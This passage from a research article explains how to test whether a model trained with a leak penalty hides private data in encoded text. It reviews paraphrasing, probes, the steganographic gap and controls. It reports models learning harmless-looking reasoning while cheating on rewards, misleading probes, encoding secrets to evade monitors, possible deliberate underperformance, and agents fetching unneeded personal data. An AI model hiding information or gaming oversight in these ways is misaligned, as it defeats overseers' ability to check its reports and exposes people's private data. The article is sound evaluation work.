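of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. The developer would need about 1,100 messages before a difference this small reached two standard errors. Asking for the whole number is a much better test for a leak of this kind. A reader would guess a random ten-digit number correctly about once in ten billion tries, so even one correct answer would be strong evidence, and 1,100 messages should produce about 22.

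### Paraphrasing the output

In another test, a second model rewrites the assistant's messages, and a reader then tries to recover the item from the rewritten version. A good paraphrase should preserve a plain statement of the patient's cover but might destroy a code that depends on the exact wording or layout.

Anthropic has used a version of this test to look for encoded reasoning, most recently in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. The method, which Roger published in 2025, starts with reasoning written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. A second model paraphrases that reasoning. The developer then trains two copies of the original model, one on the reasoning as written and the other on the paraphrases. If the copies perform equally well, the model's ability presumably did not depend on anything that paraphrasing removes.

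Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing removes codes. They trained models to hide one fact about a loan applicant in a summary, using six codes. Two relied on formatting, two on wording or grammar, and two on the summary's content. The same models then used the summaries to decide on the loans. They were right every time, but would have been right about 70% of the time without the hidden fact.

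| Where the code was | Accuracy without a paraphrase | After a mild paraphrase | After an aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording or grammar | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Content | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The mild paraphrase fully removed only one of the six codes. The aggressive paraphrase disrupted the four codes in formatting and wording, but it also damaged about 16% of the summaries. For example, it replaced exact sums with vague descriptions and in one case turned annual expenses into monthly ones. Neither paraphrase had much effect on the codes in the content, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve.

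Either result can therefore mislead. If the reader does as well as before, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrase. If the reader does worse, the paraphrase may have removed a code or some useful information. Anwar and colleagues planted their codes with worked examples, and they note that codes that emerge from reinforcement learning may be easier to disrupt.

The test is easier to interpret for a policy number because the developer knows exactly what the reader should recover. Suppose a trained reader can recover the number from the original emails but not from paraphrases that keep the patient's name, the date and the medical history. Then the wording or layout of the originals must have carried the number. If the reader can't recover the number from the originals, testing it on paraphrases provides no further information.

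### Intervening on the text

In the coin task, Skaf and colleagues changed a symbol in the model's reasoning and checked how this affected its answers. The assistant doesn't use its email to reason, so editing the email can't change what the assistant concludes. To test for a leak, the developer has to check the reader's answer instead. The developer could move a suspicious phrase from one patient's message into another's and see whether the reader's guess changes with it. If it does, the phrase probably carries the item. The test works less well if a code is spread over the whole message, and it can't find a code that the reader is unable to use.

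Removing text is not always informative either. Zhou and Tao cut the model's reasoning short in one test and deleted a middle part of it in another, then checked how often the model still gave its original answer. Among runs with the early-settling monitors, it gave the same answer 0.8% to 3.9% of the time in the heavily cheating runs and 0% to 11.7% of the time in the others. The first range lies within the second, so the tests could not distinguish the two kinds of run.

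### Reading internal activations

Even if a message looks innocent, there may be evidence inside the network. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports experiments in which open models earned reward both for completing a task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. The models could earn the task reward honestly in one environment, made up of programming problems, but only by cheating in the other. They learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat, which reproduces Baker and colleagues' result outside OpenAI.

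The researchers then applied linear probes, which take a weighted sum of activations, at the points where the models were reasoning. The probes still caught most of the cheating after the models had learned to fool the text monitor. High recall alone doesn't show how often a probe flags honest work. The researchers also found that cheating made the activations during the reasoning diverge from those during the answer, which may be another reason to validate a probe at the position where the developer will use it.

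An assistant that withholds a policy number has still read it, so a probe that looks for that number in the activations would find it whether or not the assistant leaks the number. The developer needs a probe that detects whether the assistant is passing the number on. Training one requires known examples of disclosure and withholding, and the probe might miss a new kind of encoding that doesn't resemble those examples.

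The developer also has to keep the probe out of the reward, since Wong and colleagues' models learned to mislead probes that penalised them.

### The steganographic gap

Most of these tests depend on who is reading. Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap makes this explicit by comparing a recipient who can decode the message with a sentinel who cannot.

For each reader, the usable information in a message is the improvement it brings on some chosen task:

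I = (performance with the message) − (performance without it)

The gap is then

Δ = I(recipient) − I(sentinel)

Each performance is in principle the best that a reader of that kind could achieve, but researchers estimate it from the readers they have.

Suppose the task is to name the last digit of the policy number. Without the message, both readers guess correctly 10% of the time.

| Outcome | Recipient's accuracy | Sentinel's accuracy | Recipient's gain | Sentinel's gain | Gap |
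|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 70% | 15% | 60 points | 5 points | 55 points |
| Plain leak | 95% | 95% | 85 points | 85 points | 0 |
| Withheld | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is 0 whether the assistant has told everyone or nobody. A developer who reported only the gap could mistake a plain leak for perfect withholding, so developers need to report both gains as well.

The baseline matters when one reader starts out knowing more than the other. If the recipient could already name the digit 40% of the time from an old letter, an accuracy of 70% would be a gain of 30 points, and the gap would be 25 points. Anwar and colleagues also use a normalised gap, which divides Δ by the recipient's gain. In the encoded case above it is 55/60, or about 0.92, so the sentinel misses about 92% of what the recipient gains.

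### How the gap behaved in experiments

Anwar and colleagues first tested the measure on codes they controlled. They gave the recipient a plain reasoning trace and the sentinel a copy with some of the words enciphered. As the share of enciphered words rose from 0 to 100%, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. With a weaker model as the sentinel, the gap was sometimes negative, because readable reasoning helped that model more than it helped the recipient.

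They then trained models on Skaf and colleagues' coin task. One model had no code, one had a small code, and one had a larger code that included the small one. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the recipient had the larger code and the sentinel had none. It fell to 0.29 when the sentinel had the small code, and was close to 0 when the same model was both recipient and sentinel.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on up to 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning, and readers tried to extract a secret from what it wrote. The gap grew with more training. It was smaller when the sentinel was based on GPT-4.1 than on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family share some tendencies. The choice of sentinel can therefore change the result in ways that its general ability does not predict.

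Whether a message looks encoded can also depend on how much the reader thinks about it. On the coin task, as the researchers gave the sentinel more room to think about the text, it worked out the code more often and the gap shrank.

The measure also detected all six loan codes, including the two that survived paraphrasing, with gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points. The largest gap was partly an artefact, because the summaries were in a style unfamiliar to the sentinel. When the sentinel first restated each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which reduced the gap by about 17 points.

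### Finding someone who can read the code

In these experiments, the researchers knew who could read the code because they had trained that reader or shown it the plain text. A developer who has trained a model with a leak penalty doesn't know whether the model uses a code, let alone who can read it.

A copy of the trained assistant is an obvious choice for detecting encoded information, but a model can't always recover information from its own text. In Anwar and colleagues' other loan experiment, the trained model could not recover the nationality that had shaped its summaries. A copy might also perform badly on purpose, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

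The developer could instead train a recipient on messages whose policy numbers are known, as in the tests that change the protected item, and use the same recipient without that training as the sentinel. A large gap between the two would mean that the messages contain a regularity that has to be learned. This is probably the most practical approach. But a recipient trained on thousands of labelled emails is a poor stand-in for the clinic's receptionist, and is closer to an outsider who can collect many messages and find out some of the numbers.

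Anwar and colleagues set three conditions for using the gap. The tester must be able to show the same message to different readers, evaluate their responses safely, and see the effect of any hidden information during the test. Emails about appointments should usually meet the first two conditions. They fail the third if the recipient doesn't use the information until much later.

They also prove that the gap can be zero even when information is hidden, if the recipient needs a further fact to understand the message and the test omits that fact. A second proof shows that, for any finite set of test questions, some hidden message goes undetected, although that message can't help answer any of those questions. This second result matters less for protected items, because the developer knows which questions to ask.

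### Controls

Even a clear sign of encoding doesn't show that the leak penalty caused it. The developer should run the same tests on the model from before training, and on a second model that goes through the same training without the penalty.

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) show why the second comparison is necessary. They used reinforcement learning to train three models on about 1,000 factual questions that involved no private data. Before and after this training, they gave each model 200 names from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails, and asked for each person's email address. They excluded addresses that a model could work out from the person's name.

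| Model | Addresses recalled before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

An address counted as recalled if it appeared in any of several attempts. The figures after training come from each model's best checkpoint, which probably exaggerates the increase somewhat.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. When asked about 100 invented people, the models never produced the invented addresses, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Greater willingness to answer questions doesn't explain it either, at least for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose refusal rate stayed at 8.8%. Qwen3-8B's results on a short test of general knowledge showed no lasting decline. A developer who had checked only refusals and general ability would have missed the change.

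Fairoze and colleagues saw a related effect with secrets in the context. The uncertainty left to a reader trying to recover a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits to 1.37 over the successive training stages of OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model.

Suppose readers can learn about the patient's cover from 4% of messages before training, 9% after training without the penalty, and 6% after training with it. The penalty reduced leakage by a third compared with training without it. Comparing the penalized model with the original model instead would make it seem that the penalty had increased leakage by half.

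Zhou and Tao's results differed between seeds, so one run of each kind isn't enough. If a training method leads to disguise in a third of runs, there is about a 30% chance that none of three runs will show it. With ten runs, the chance falls below 2%. Comparing methods also takes more than three runs each. Zhou and Tao note that even if one monitor had failed in all three runs and another in none, the difference would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.1).

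### Task success and access to the item

The developer should report leak rates for completed tasks as well as for all tasks, so that failed bookings aren't mistaken for withholding. The developer also has to check that the assistant had the protected item.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, measured this earlier step. They gave ten agents 1,182 tasks that could each be completed with a limited set of data, and recorded whether the agents fetched personal data beyond it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did so in 6.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52.0%. But the Llama model completed 54.5% of its tasks, while Sonnet completed 86.5%. When the researchers counted only completed tasks, the rate of unnecessary access rose for every agent, by up to about three percentage points.

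After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked it a question designed to bring out a sensitive item. In 6.6% of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fetched unnecessary data but did not reveal the sensitive item in either its answer to the task or its reply to this question. The figure was lower for every other agent. These cases look like withholding, but a semantic judge decided what counted as revealing, and it could have missed an encoded disclosure.

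The developer may also make the opposite mistake, crediting the leak penalty with teaching the booking assistant to keep secrets when its emails are clean only because it never opened the insurance file. A log of what the assistant read would show that it never had the file's contents to leak.

### Matching the results to the outcomes

The table applies when the detector in the reward no longer flags anything and the tests cover everything the assistant writes, including form fields, logs and messages to other agents. The ordinary reader is a capable model that has not been trained for the task. The trained reader is the same model after training on messages whose protected items are known.

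| Outcome | Semantic judge | Ordinary reader | Trained reader | Trained reader after a paraphrase | Booking made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item never read | Silent | Chance | Chance | Chance | Yes |
| Withholding without a trace | Silent | Chance | Chance | Chance | Yes |
| Withholding by avoidance | Silent | Near or below chance | Above chance | Uncertain | Yes |
| Refusal or failure | Silent | Chance | Chance | Chance | No |
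| Reworded disclosure | Usually fires | High | High | High | Yes |
| Thematic leakage | Mostly silent | Somewhat above chance | Higher | Mostly unchanged | Yes |
| Encoding in wording or layout | Mostly silent | Near chance | High | Often lower | Yes |
| Encoding in content | Mostly silent | Near chance | High | High | Yes |
| Encoding that no available reader can learn | Silent | Chance | Chance | Chance | Yes |

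Nobody has published an experiment that runs all of these tests on a model trained with a leak penalty. The entries are expectations based on the separate studies, and real results would be less tidy.

Rewording is the easiest disguise to identify, because the ordinary and trained readers both do well and the judge usually flags the leak. An evaluation can also tell a learnable encoding from complete withholding, because the trained reader does much better than the ordinary one when the model is encoding. If the run without the penalty shows no such difference, and the result holds across several seeds, the penalty probably caused the encoding.

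Some outcomes give the same results in every column. An item the assistant never read looks like one it withheld without a trace, though a log of what it read can distinguish them. Complete withholding also looks like a code that no available reader can learn, and no log can distinguish those two. Better readers and more messages make such a code less likely, and a well-validated probe might provide some evidence, but these tests can't rule it out.

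Avoidance is also hard to tell from a faint or occasional code, since a trained reader would do somewhat better than chance with both. If the reader could recover whole policy numbers from single messages, that would point to a code. If it does only slightly better than chance across many messages, the developer may not be able to tell whether the assistant is encoding information or being too careful to avoid revealing it.
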